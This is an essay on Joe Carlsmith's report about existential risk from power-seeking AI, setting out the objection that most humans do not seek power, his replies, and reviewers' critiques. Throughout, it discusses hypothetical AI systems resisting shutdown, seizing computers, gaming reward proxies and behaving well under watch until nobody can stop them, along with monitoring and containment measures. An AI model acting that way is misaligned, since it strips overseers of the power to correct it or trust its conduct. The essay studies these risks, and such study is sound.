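# Joe Carlsmith on why most people do not seek power, and what that shows about AI

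## The report and the objection that most people do not seek power

Joe Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) is a report of about seventy pages on whether advanced artificial intelligence could leave humanity permanently without control of its own future. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He examines the worry that people may build AI systems that make plans and understand the world well, and that some of these systems may have goals their makers did not intend. Such systems may try to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal, and humans may be unable to take it back. One objection is that people also make plans and understand the world, yet most of them never try to take over anything.

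Carlsmith made the draft public in April 2021 and asked for feedback. In his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described it as part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but as his own rough and unstable views, not the institution's. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. (An existential catastrophe, in the definition he borrows from the philosopher Toby Ord, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.)

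The 5% that people often quote from the report is Carlsmith's estimate from April 2021. In a March 2022 talk to Harvard Effective Altruism, he raised it to above 10% (Carlsmith 2022). He added a note with the same change to the draft in May, and in June he posted the report, including the note, to the preprint server arXiv. He left the definitions, premises and original arithmetic unchanged. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume from Oxford University Press. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he still puts the risk at more than 10%.

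### The terms

Carlsmith uses "power" broadly in the report, to mean anything that helps many different agents in a given environment pursue many different objectives. This includes money, computing resources, energy, skilled labour and influence over people. In one of his examples, an AI system is in charge of an electrical grid, and both extra computers and continued control of the grid would be forms of power for it.

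The systems Carlsmith worries about have three properties, and he calls them APS systems after the initials. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that brings significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A person does this when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it, but a thermostat doesn't. *Strategic awareness* means that the system's model is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A grid controller would be an APS system if it was better at engineering than the best human engineers, planned how to route the current, and could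 work out what would happen if it had twice the computing power or if its operators tried to switch it off.

Suppose the designers want the controller to supply towns A and B, but in certain storms it supplies only A. It may have misjudged how much current a line could carry, which is incompetence. But if a flaw in its objectives makes it aim to supply only A in those storms, Carlsmith calls the behaviour *misaligned*, because the designers did not intend it and the fault lies in what the system is trying to do. In the 2022 talk he drew the same distinction between employees. One who gives a bad presentation has failed at the job, while one who cleverly steals the firm's money is succeeding at the wrong thing. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous test for telling incompetence from misalignment in every case.

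A blackout in town B may do a lot of harm, but the harm is mostly confined to the town. If the controller instead hacks into other computers to find better ways of supplying A, or resists when the operators try to take the grid away from it, it is engaging in misaligned power-seeking (PS). A system is *fully PS-aligned* if it never seeks power in misaligned ways on any physically possible input, however unlikely, and *practically PS-aligned* if it never does so on the inputs it will in fact receive. A controller that would seize outside computers only in a kind of storm that never occurs is practically but not fully PS-aligned. Inputs here are information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, so directly rewriting its internals doesn't count. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier, who can be loyal even though brain surgery could change that.

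Safety ultimately depends on practical PS-alignment. Full PS-alignment is attractive because nobody would have to predict or control what the system will encounter.

### Six premises and a number

The argument runs up to 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The figures are Carlsmith's from April 2021.

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65%.
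2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned in use than to build ones that would not be, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together doing more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
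6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is 0.051, so the "about 5%" is right. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit the premises. He also asked readers to treat all of these numbers as very tentative. In a reply to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said his estimate ranged from 0.1% with low-end inputs to 40% with high-end inputs.

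One of those commenters thought 95% confidence that there would be no catastrophe was very high, and was suspicious of the method. If someone breaks a claim into enough steps and hesitates to call any single step nearly certain, the product of the probabilities will be small whether or not the claim is true. Carlsmith shared some of this concern in his 2022 talk. In the report he had already rerun the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and arrived at 4.55%. This is a weak check, because he chose both sets of numbers and knew the first answer when he chose the second. Carlsmith himself doubted that it did much to reduce the bias.

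Only premises 3, 4 and 5 depend on AI systems seeking power. Premises 1 and 2 are about whether people will be able to build APS systems and will want to, and premise 6 is about how bad humanity's loss of power would be. The probabilities Carlsmith gave premises 3 to 5 in 2021 multiply to 0.104. He therefore put the chance that misaligned power-seeking would disempower humanity at about one in ten, assuming people can build APS systems and want to.

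Premise 3 is the most vulnerable to this objection. If APS systems had no particular tendency to seek power, it should not be especially hard to build ones that don't, and the argument would lose most of its force. Lowering the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 10%, with the others unchanged, reduces the overall probability from 5.1% to 1.3%.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Carlsmith's reason to expect such a tendency is a hypothesis he calls Instrumental Convergence. "Instrumental" means that a system seeks power as a means to something else, and "convergence" means that systems with quite different ends would seek the same means. His version concerns an APS system that is less than fully aligned, meaning that it behaves in misaligned ways on at least some physically possible inputs. If some of this misaligned behaviour involves "strategically-aware agentic planning in pursuit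 of problematic objectives", he holds that "in general and by default" we should expect the system to be less than fully PS-aligned as well.

With the definitions filled in, the thesis goes from "misaligned on some inputs" to "seeks power in misaligned ways on some inputs". The two sets of inputs can differ. The controller that favours town A in storms might seek power only on another occasion, such as when an engineer comes to replace it. That occasion might never arise, so the thesis does not by itself show that any system will fail to be *practically* PS-aligned, which is what premise 3 is about. Carlsmith made a stronger claim in the 2022 talk, that planned misaligned behaviour on some inputs strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking "on those inputs too". The report's claim is weaker and easier to defend because it does not require the inputs to be the same.

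Carlsmith's basic argument is that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so a system with a problematic objective has an incentive to gain power, and strategic awareness lets it notice that incentive. He also explains this in terms of options. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others is more likely to be able to reach a good one if it has more options. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, following Steve Omohundro, had listed the usual forms such power takes. An agent does better at most goals if it stays in existence, since the grid controller, for example, cannot supply town A after someone has switched it off. It also does better if it keeps its goals from being changed, becomes more intelligent, develops technology and acquires resources.

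If power is defined as whatever helps with most objectives, it is useful "almost by definition", but that doesn't show how any actual system will behave. Predicting that requires two further claims. The first, that money, computers and influence are useful for most of what a system might want, is hard to dispute. The second, that a planner able to see this will act on it, could be false. Carlsmith therefore calls the thesis an empirical claim, not a conceptual one. He imagines an APS grid controller that plans cleverly to send current only to town A and never considers plans that involve gaining power. The definitions don't rule out such a system, and training might even produce one, since trainers will presumably select against any power-seeking they observe. He suspects that this would be delicate to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking a fact that it was well placed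 to recognise and that would serve its objective.

Carlsmith's experimental evidence was slight. OpenAI had trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave neither team any direct reward for touching the objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders even locked ramps away so that the seekers could not use them. Carlsmith grants that the environment was very simple, that it is unclear how much the agents planned, and that nobody was trying to discourage them from grabbing things.

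When a questioner at the 2022 talk asked why anyone should believe the thesis, Carlsmith mentioned formal results by the researcher Alex Turner, in which systems optimising for a large class of objectives have reason to move towards states that leave more options open. He also offered humans as an example, since they like money, and money is a generic form of power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, and that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish one.

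### The objection from human behaviour

Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, used a joke about his roommate as evidence against the thesis. His talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), given in Zagreb that October, answers Bostrom's book of the same name with a series of short arguments, one of them "The Argument From My Roommate". The roommate was the most intelligent person Ceglowski had ever met, and spent his days lying around with a bong and World of Warcraft. Ceglowski sees no reason to assume that any intelligent agent would want to improve itself without end or conquer the galaxy because that would serve its goals. He suggests that an AI might use its immense powers of persuasion to have people bring it brownies, and otherwise do very little. He also argues that complex minds probably have complex motivations, so the machine in Bostrom's well-known example, which turns the universe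 into paper clips, would more likely spend its time writing poems about paper clips.

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science piece adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker accuses the pessimists of confusing intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, whatever the goal is, and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He knows of no law by which intelligent agents must become "ruthless conquistadors". In the book he adds that we already know of one advanced form of intelligence without this defect, women. Carlsmith cites the line in a footnote, next to Ceglowski's example of his roommate. Pinker repeats the remark in a Big Think video, where he suggests it may be no coincidence that the people who expect smart machines to want to dominate all belong to one gender.

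Pinker's remark about women is imprecise as evidence, because many women seek money, office and influence, all of which count as power on Carlsmith's definition. But he seems clearly right that great intelligence can exist without a desire for conquest.

Pinker also makes an evolutionary argument. He writes that natural selection is competitive, so in humans reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but a designed machine need not have those goals. Here he accepts that humans tend to seek power and explains why, whereas the roommate argument is that intelligent planners need not have that tendency at all. Carlsmith treats the two as separate objections and notes that they may conflict.

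Carlsmith claims only that misaligned planners will seek power in general and by default, so a single person who doesn't seek it wouldn't refute him. The objection needs many such people, and there are many. Most adults make plans, know what a fortune or a high office would do for them, and have objectives that differ from those of the people around them. They look after their own survival, want food, shelter and a reasonable income, and mostly seek no more than that. When people do seek more, we tend to attribute it to greed or ambition, or to a goal with no natural stopping point, such as having as much of something as possible everywhere and for all time. If some strategic planners are like that and others are not, the difference must come from something other than strategic planning, and the builders of AI would only have to leave that out.

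Carlsmith also cannot easily dismiss people as the wrong kind of planner, because he bases his definitions on them. Human travel planning is his model of agentic planning, and his rough standard for strategic awareness is the ability to answer questions about gaining and losing power about as well as a human can. People are also by far the best-documented strategic planners, so their behavior should count for more than that of two teams of simulated agents moving blocks and ramps. The only APS property that most individuals lack is advanced capability, since they do not outperform the best humans at anything that would bring them great power.

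## Carlsmith's answer in 2021: why people hold back, and when they would not

Carlsmith grants much of the objection. He writes that whether an agent seeks power in practice depends on how its capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact, so strategic planning alone doesn't determine whether it will. But he still thinks planning and power-seeking are linked. People have ordinary reasons for holding back, and he thinks most of them would take more power if those reasons went away.

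People hold back partly because most are about as capable as the opponents they would face in a bid for power. Laws and social pressure penalize many ways of gaining power, and everyone has limited time and strength. Many people also refuse to lie, steal or kill for power because they think it wrong. Carlsmith says people treat these ethical constraints as important in themselves, not merely as a way to stay out of trouble.

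Carlsmith expects almost everyone to seek some kinds of power in some circumstances, especially when they can easily get and keep it. Devoting themselves to starting a billion-dollar company makes no sense for most people, because the return on the effort is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also says that human power-seeking seems to him "plenty dangerous" even with ethics and law to check it.

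The passage has the same wording in the 2021 draft and the version Carlsmith later posted to arXiv, except that a footnote dates Pinker's book to 2017 in the draft and 2018 in the later version. Carlsmith added a note to the draft in May 2022, after its release, so the original wording could have been slightly different.

In the report's terms, most people are practically but not fully PS-aligned, though the terms apply only loosely because nobody designed us. People behave well in the situations they actually meet but would behave worse in some that they don't. This fits the convergence thesis, but it gives less support to premise 3, which is about the inputs that systems will actually receive.

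### The company and the cheque

Carlsmith gives no figures for his example, but a simple inequality shows how it works. An agent has reason to seek power when

p × V − C > B

Here p is the chance of success and V is what success would be worth to the agent. C is the cost of trying, which includes effort, money, the risk of punishment and how much the agent minds what it would have to do. B is the value of the best alternative.

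In an invented example, a woman has a 1 in 100,000 chance of building a company that would bring her $1 billion. It would take ten years, and she values the strain and lost savings at $200,000. Her alternative is a job that pays $80,000 a year, or $800,000 over the same period. The expected gain from the company is $10,000, which is less than the cost of trying, so she takes the job. Her chance of success would have to be more than 1 in 1,000 for the company to be the better choice. With the cheque, p is nearly 1, V is still $1 billion, and C and B together are the value of a few minutes, so she crosses the street.

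Greater ability mainly raises p. If she were so talented that her chance was 1 in 100, the expected gain would be $10 million and she should start the company. Ability can also lower C, since a more able person may finish sooner or be harder to catch, and raise V, since she can do more with the power once she has it. Carlsmith means all of this when he writes of the capability to "get, use, and maintain" power. But ability tends to raise B as well. Someone that talented could probably earn far more than $80,000 elsewhere, although here the alternative would have to be worth more than $9.8 million to change her mind. A very capable AI system might likewise have good alternatives to seizing power, depending on how much its operators let it achieve by permitted means.

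An inequality like this can fit almost any choice after the fact. If somebody turns down power, one can always say that the drawbacks must have been large or the alternative good. The only testable prediction is about changes, that more people should take power as its drawbacks shrink or it becomes easier to get.

Carlsmith saw a related weakness in his own reasoning. The thesis relies on the prediction that we should expect a system to seek power if it is planning in pursuit of problematic objectives, power would promote those objectives, and its model of the world lets it recognise this. His reasons for human restraint are mostly reasons why power would not promote people's objectives. But he warns that "planning" and "awareness" in a looser sense may not support such predictions at all, and that it is easy to switch between the loose and strict senses without noticing. He remains sympathetic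 to the thesis, but lists this part of the argument among his top candidates for where the abstractions might mislead.

### Limited ambition

The calculation treats $1 billion as worth a thousand times as much as $1 million, which isn't true for many people. This is central to the objection, yet Carlsmith lists ability, law, time and ethics as reasons people hold back, and barely considers the possibility that most people never try to make a billion dollars because they have little use for it.

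If the woman in the example has no use for anything beyond $5 million, V is $5 million however large the company grows. With a 1 in 100 chance of success, her expected gain is only $50,000, and she would need a 20% chance before the company was worth the trouble. She would still cross the street for the cheque, as would someone who wants the whole billion, so the cheque example doesn't show which kind of person is more common.

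In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Respondents picked the lottery prize they would hope to win, with options from $10,000 to $100 billion, according to Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life*. This is close to offering people a blank cheque. Fewer than 25% chose the $100 billion, and most thought $10 million or less would be enough, according to one of the researchers in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article from CUSP, a research centre on sustainable prosperity.

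Some economists replied that the study had missed evidence that human wants are insatiable, and pointed to work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues on American survey data from 1975 to 1991. The question was also hypothetical and concerned only the respondent's own ideal life. A person who wants to rid the world of malaria could spend the whole $100 billion and need more. Still, most respondents chose $10 million or less when they could have named any sum on the list without giving anything up, and neither law nor lack of ability explains that choice.

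The cheque example therefore shows that people accept easy gains, not that they want unlimited power. It also leaves out ethics, because nobody loses anything when the woman picks up her cheque. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* uses a less innocent example, robbing a bank. Its author has plenty of uses for money, but would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most of us want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few seek control of the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing, not just out of reach.

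Carlsmith's wording of the thesis requires only the second of these claims, which the cheque example supports for people. Premise 5, in which power-seeking grows until humanity has lost control, requires something closer to the third. For that to hold, AI systems would need objectives that keep benefiting from more power, and would have to lack whatever makes robbing a bank unthinkable to most people. Human behaviour gives little reason to expect either by default.

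### Using the same restraints on AI

Carlsmith suggests that the lack of overt power-seeking in people may point to ways of keeping control of AI systems that are not fully PS-aligned. He divides the task into two parts. Designers must give the system objectives that don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, and they and others must keep it from receiving inputs outside that set. The wider the set, the less they need to control what the system encounters. They can work on the system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances, which also determine whether a person seeks power. He thinks some combination of these approaches might well work, but he sees problems with each.

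**Objectives.** A conscience and modest wants are both part of a person's objectives, but they are hard to give to a machine. Designers often have to train a system on a proxy, something that usually goes along with what they want but doesn't always. One AI system, rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks again and again. High ratings from a human judge are also a proxy. They work well while the judge understands what the system is doing, but a more capable system may find ways to earn them by hiding information or manipulating the judge. Carlsmith points out that we want advanced AI because it can find solutions we wouldn't think of, and that ability also makes it hard to foresee how a proxy will fail.

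Even a perfect measure of good behaviour may not be enough, because most current methods search for a system that performs well and don't set its objectives directly. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and will go to the arrow even when someone moves it away from the exit. It is also not enough for the system to understand what its designers want. Carlsmith imagines agents trained to get bananas in a world full of people. They might learn to understand what people want very well, and do it as long as people gave them bananas for it, while still wanting only bananas.

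Carlsmith's report suggests that designers who can't choose a system's objectives exactly might at least limit its ambition, by aiming for broad types of objectives that give it less reason to seek power. He is most interested in short-term ("myopic") objectives. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he gives the example of a system that cares only about the next five minutes. It has little reason to spend a year behaving well to gain a position of trust, because the reward would come too late to count. It is also more likely to give up power once it has finished using it. But a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time, so a time limit that is safe for one system may be too long for a more capable one. People will also want systems that run factories, companies and scientific experiments over long periods, and training on tasks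 with many steps tends to produce longer-term objectives.

Carlsmith briefly mentions objectives that "benefit less from marginal resources", in a list with objectives that penalise high-impact actions, forbid lying, or give weight to law and ethics for their own sake. He says they face the same problems with proxies and search. He may be right, but this is a very short treatment of something that seems to explain a good deal of human restraint. A system with such objectives would be like the woman with no use for more than $5 million. She still picks up the cheque, so limited ambition wouldn't stop a system from taking power it could get with almost no effort or risk. But it would give the system much less reason to run large risks for more.

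People hold back from seeking power partly because they are no more capable than those around them, and designers could likewise limit what an AI system can do. A less capable system is easier to predict and correct. It would also find power harder to get and use, so it has more reason to cooperate and accept what people give it. Designers could, for example, keep systems specialised. A system that is good at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems much less dangerous and could be about as useful for curing cancer. But specialisation doesn't guarantee safety, since a system that excelled only at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread very far.

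This approach is weak because developers have strong incentives to make the best systems more capable. A method that works only below a certain level of ability will become obsolete as developers pass that level. Carlsmith suggests people might use safe systems of limited ability to help devise methods for the next ones, but those systems might not produce an adequate plan either.

Carlsmith uses the example of Bob, a contractor, to show how circumstances can hold people back. Carlsmith and Bob each want money for themselves, but Carlsmith can still hire Bob safely. He pays Bob for the work and doesn't give him access to the company's bank account. Even if Bob had a chance to steal, the law and his reputation would give him reasons not to. Withholding access limits Bob's options, and the pay and the threat of punishment change his incentives. Designers could do the same with AI by keeping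 a system off the internet, monitoring it, and rewarding it for cooperation.

This works because Bob's abilities are limited. If he were better at hacking, he might get into the account without his employer knowing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less. In the inequality, greater skill raises p and lowers the part of C that comes from the risk of punishment, even though Bob's objectives stay the same. Security and monitoring therefore have to improve as fast as the systems they are meant to restrain. Carlsmith notes that people could use other AI systems to help with this. Testing is also limited, because a system in real use has more influence over the world than one under test, and a sophisticated system might recognise the difference.

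Greater ability doesn't weaken ethical restraint in the same way. If Bob thinks theft is wrong, learning to hack gives him a new opportunity but no new reason to take it. The analogy with people is therefore more reassuring where restraint comes from ethics and modest wants than where it comes from law and from having equals in power. Carlsmith's doubts about ethics and modest wants concern whether designers can reliably instill them in an AI system.

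### Plans that never come to mind

Some human restraint doesn't seem to involve weighing anything up. Hardly anyone who wants a promotion even considers murdering the other candidate. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on earlier stages of the report, gave murder as an example of an option people rarely consider, perhaps because others have successfully reinforced the rule against it. Training might similarly keep an AI from considering some options. The grid controller that never considers gaining power would be an example of this kind of planning, which Carlsmith calls "pruned".

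He replies in a footnote that murder is usually a bad way for people to get what they want. They are strongly averse to it and face many other constraints and incentives against it, so it makes sense for them not to spend time considering it. He expects people to consider murder much more often when it would regularly serve their objectives, and suggests sociopaths in a violent and lawless environment as a possible example. The pruned grid controller would be in a different position from most people, because gaining power would help it.

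The reply is plausible, but it rests on Carlsmith's expectations, and he offers no evidence for it. His example also changes two things at once, since the sociopath lacks the usual aversion to killing and lives where killing is advantageous. We therefore can't infer from it how often an ordinary person would consider murder in the same place. And if people are averse to murder partly because of how others brought them up, then reinforcement can change what someone wants as well as what they think about, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train AI systems in the same way. Carlsmith says the line is blurry between a system that doesn't consider bad plans and one whose objectives rank them very low.

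A harder problem is that trainers can select only against the power-seeking they observe. In another footnote, Carlsmith asks how far such selection would remove the behaviour across all physically possible inputs, including those not seen in training, but leaves the question open.

### The objection from evolution

Carlsmith then considers the opposite objection, that people do seek power, but because of their evolutionary history. He cites Pinker and a 2019 article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. He notes that one could also blame culture or the economic system. Ceglowski, for instance, called Bostrom's list of useful sub-goals a "quasi-sociopathic checklist" that AI believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be following themselves.

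Carlsmith first replies that some versions of this objection miss his argument. He bases it on the claim that power helps with most objectives, rather than on people's own power-seeking, and that claim would be true whatever had made people the way they are. He adds that some ways of training AI resemble evolution, such as large simulated environments in which many agents compete, or the league of rival players that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft.

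The objection does weaken the cheque example as evidence about AI. If natural selection gave people a taste for resources, they might cross the street because of that taste, and a machine without it might not cross. Carlsmith raised this possibility himself in the 2022 talk, asking whether people like money because of a human quirk or because they are agents who want to influence the world. Money is probably a better example than status or dominance, because people mostly want it for what they can do with it. But we can't answer the question from human behaviour alone, since every human planner has the same evolutionary history.

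Carlsmith gives more weight to a stronger version of the objection. Evolution didn't select for people who leave power alone, and often selected directly for those who sought it. AI developers can try to train systems that don't seek power, and this may not be very hard. But he also uses evolution as an example of how selection can go wrong. It selected for organisms that pass on their genes, yet it produced people who want sex and status and who use birth control. Developers who select for restraint could still end up with a system that has other goals and showed restraint in training because that was how to do well.

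## What the reviewers said, 2021 to 2023

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of Carlsmith's draft, and twelve reviewers let it publish theirs. They included philosophers, AI safety researchers and two anonymous reviewers (a software engineer and an academic computer scientist). Most filled in a form that went through the argument and included a question about the rough probability of each premise. Carlsmith published the reviews, many with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, along with a table of the reviewers' estimates and main objections. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

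Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review to the others in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. In October 2023 he added reviews by 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. The forecasting company Good Judgment had recruited them with funding from Open Philanthropy.

The form had a question about whether the discussion of alignment, including the convergence thesis, was persuasive, but none about why most people don't seek power. So a reviewer who never mentioned people may have had no view on Carlsmith's answer to the objection.

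Three reviewers discussed humans. Ben Garfinkel wrote about human psychology and evolution, and Leopold Aschenbrenner about how people, companies and countries restrain one another. According to Carlsmith's table, Levinstein wanted more attention to the fact that humans aren't especially power-seeking. In his review, David Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for the convergence thesis, and in 2023 he added the comparison with people. Nate Soares discussed what the thesis requires, but not human restraint.

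The other seven reviewers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland, Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and the anonymous reviewers. They wrote about matters such as when APS systems will arrive and how people would respond to early accidents. The main objections Carlsmith lists for them don't concern the human comparison or the thesis, though Tarsney later took up the thesis directly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

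### The couch potato

Garfinkel thought the report was much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, and he agreed with a large part of it. But in his answers to the form *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he said he found its treatment of instrumental convergence the least convincing part.

Garfinkel is uneasy about describing AI systems in terms of "objectives", because the word makes readers imagine something single-minded. His counterexample is a couch potato who mostly stays home playing video games, runs errands and occasionally sees friends. This person makes plans, if only by thinking about the gym and deciding to stay in, and surely understands what power is good for. If we imagine building such a system by balancing its objectives, the task sounds like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object so that it stays still, when one misplaced rocket would send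 it flying. He doubts that real couch potatoes depend on any such balance, or that they would start grabbing power if their wants changed slightly.

Garfinkel adds that people's restraint doesn't come from low intelligence, extreme short-sightedness, a wish to have little impact or a ban on considering certain plans. Those are close to the methods Carlsmith had suggested for restraining AI. If Garfinkel is right, people show that a planner can be harmless without any of them, though he doesn't say what restrains people instead.

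Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as eating snacks, watching good films and avoiding taxes. He also thought most of them would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. The jumping-jacks example repeats the cheque example and has the same weakness.

His other reply is better. Developers want systems that greatly outperform people at science, strategy or hacking, and a couch potato with those abilities might be dangerous even if its wants were ordinary. But he then conceded that people who are very good at science and engineering can be like couch potatoes in many ways, and he didn't find it hard to imagine raising their scientific ability without changing their power-seeking much. This is a substantial concession, but it is based on people with abilities in the human range, and a system far outside that range would have options that no gifted but unambitious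 scientist has had.

### Training a planner to hold back

Garfinkel accepts one version of the convergence thesis. He thinks that for the vast majority of possible objectives a system with a detailed model of the world could have, the best strategy would involve gaining power in harmful ways. But he doubts Carlsmith's empirical claim that a planner with some flaw in its objectives will, by default, seek power in misaligned ways.

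Garfinkel's example is a system that people train not to harm anyone and not to walk through fire exits. The trainers penalise violence and anything close to it, in many forms, but the training area has only one fire exit. The system learns to avoid violence in general, but only that one fire exit. In a new building it remains peaceful but sometimes walks through fire exits. Its objectives are flawed, yet it doesn't seek power, and Garfinkel sees no reason to think such systems would be rare. Carlsmith called the example useful. He acknowledged that his definition covers objectives about how to act as well as what to bring about, and that the link to power-seeking seems closer for the second kind.

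Garfinkel also describes a toy car that can either leave its engine off or turn it on and then change its speed at each of several steps. With six steps and five possible changes at each, the car has 5⁶, or 15,625, possible journeys with the engine on and only one with it off, so turning it on is best under nearly every ranking of the outcomes. With 100 possible changes at each step, the number of journeys rises to a trillion. But a trainer can teach the car to leave the engine off just as easily in both cases, by giving negative feedback whenever it starts. We therefore can't judge how hard it is to train a system not to seek power from the number of objectives that power would serve.

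The car is very simple and does no planning, so Garfinkel asks what might go wrong in a more complicated case. Training might not carry over to new situations, as in Carlsmith's example of the maze and the green arrow. But Garfinkel thinks that if trainers had consistently penalised every form of coercion, it would take an extremely large failure of this sort to produce a system that tries to conquer the world. Human judges might also reward bad behaviour by mistake, but they would have to reward worse and worse behaviour over a long period to turn a personal assistant into a conqueror.

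Carlsmith was more worried about systems that behave well for bad reasons. A system trained to do science might come to want to learn as much science as possible, even if that harmed people. If it realised that harming people now would get it stopped, it would behave well until nobody could stop it, and training would keep rewarding it. Carlsmith admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and that it was unclear whether training would produce such an objective.

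Garfinkel has some sympathy with this worry, because planning can hide a change in behaviour. He imagines a Bond villain who has to learn world domination by trial and error, as people learn to ride a bicycle, and whose early attempts somebody would notice. A villain who can rehearse in his head might give no warning, and the same might be true of an AI whose planning nobody can inspect. But this only explains how a system could conceal that it wanted power, not why it would want power, which the convergence thesis is meant to explain.

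The disagreement is partly about which failures are natural for a technology. A plane can easily crash if its builders aren't careful, but no sensible way of making trousers produces a pair that explodes. Garfinkel thinks it is still an open question where AI that kills everyone falls between these two cases. Carlsmith liked the comparison. He said much of the concern about AI is based on the assumption that power-seeking is a very natural failure for strategic planners, and that if this is false, "things are really looking up".

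### What evolution rewarded

Carlsmith wrote in the report that human power-seeking is quite compatible with the convergence thesis. Garfinkel wasn't inclined to change his mind much because of this, since violence and manipulation often helped people pass on their genes during human evolution. He recalled that, on high-end estimates of violent death, there may have been about one murder committed for every four people who passed on their genes. Developers, by contrast, would almost never reward an AI for opportunistic murder, and might regularly reward it for letting people switch it off.

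Because evolution often rewarded aggression, Garfinkel would expect people to have aggressive tendencies whether or not Carlsmith's main arguments are correct. By the same reasoning, human restraint is more informative than it looks.

Garfinkel makes this argument cautiously, because evolution also punished aggression, through retaliation and ostracism. But he is reassured that such mixed feedback still made some acts close to unthinkable. He asks the reader to imagine achieving a cherished goal by disembowelling an acquaintance with bare hands and teeth. Almost everyone would refuse. He expects people would refuse even more reliably if evolution had never rewarded violence, and he finds it fairly easy to imagine training an AI to react the same way to many unwanted ways of gaining power.

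Garfinkel's point answers Carlsmith's footnote about murder, which dealt with planners that never consider killing anyone. Garfinkel's system may well consider it, but rates the plan so badly that almost no benefit could outweigh it, so it gradually stops considering such plans. Carlsmith replied that not murdering would then be part of the system's objectives. He agreed that this might work, even if the objectives were flawed in other ways, and called it one of his main sources of optimism.

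He also listed several difficulties. Trainers would have to define bad power-seeking well enough to penalise it, and the system's aversion to it would have to survive large increases in ability. A system that learned not to murder people might freeze them cryonically instead. Trainers also can't penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because a useful system has to stay in operation and learn new information.

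The problem with substitutes also arises with people. Many who could never kill someone with their own hands have ordered bombings or worked for organisations that did terrible things at a distance. Garfinkel's example is one of the most repellent ways to gain anything. It shows that an aversion can be very strong, but not that it extends to quieter ways of doing similar harm. An AI system would probably have many quiet ways to gain power.

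### Power that is useful and power that agents pursue

Thorstad, a philosopher, discussed Carlsmith's report at greater length in his blog series "Exaggerating the risks" (parts 6 to 8, according to his *Blog update*). In 2023 he argued that Carlsmith had conflated the claim that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will actually pursue power. He considers the first claim nearly trivial for sophisticated agents, since humans, toddlers and even toads would be more likely to get what they want with more power and resources. It doesn't follow that any of them is disposed to try to disempower humanity.

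Thorstad wanted an argument that artificial agents who would benefit from power, and know it, are likely to seek enough of it to disempower everyone, and he said he had not seen one. He makes the same distinction between benefiting from power and seeking it in a later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

Toads and toddlers are easy to rule out as counterexamples to Carlsmith's thesis, because they lack the strategic awareness it requires. Most adults have that awareness, though, and they don't try to disempower humanity.

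Thorstad does expect the convergence thesis to prove more than Carlsmith claims it does, since an AI that took over a few outside computers would fit the thesis without disempowering anyone. His objection is strongest against premise 5, which requires small grabs for power to grow into very large ones, because they won't necessarily grow that large just because power is useful.

### Restraint from competitors

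In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) takes a much darker view of people than Garfinkel does. He sees society as "a collection of depraved agents", including individuals, groups and nations, that keep one another in check by competing. His main example is China, which he describes as very misaligned and probably power-seeking, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He gives Amazon as a milder example. Neither has taken over the world, and he expects competition, with help from other AI systems, to restrain misaligned AI in much the same way.

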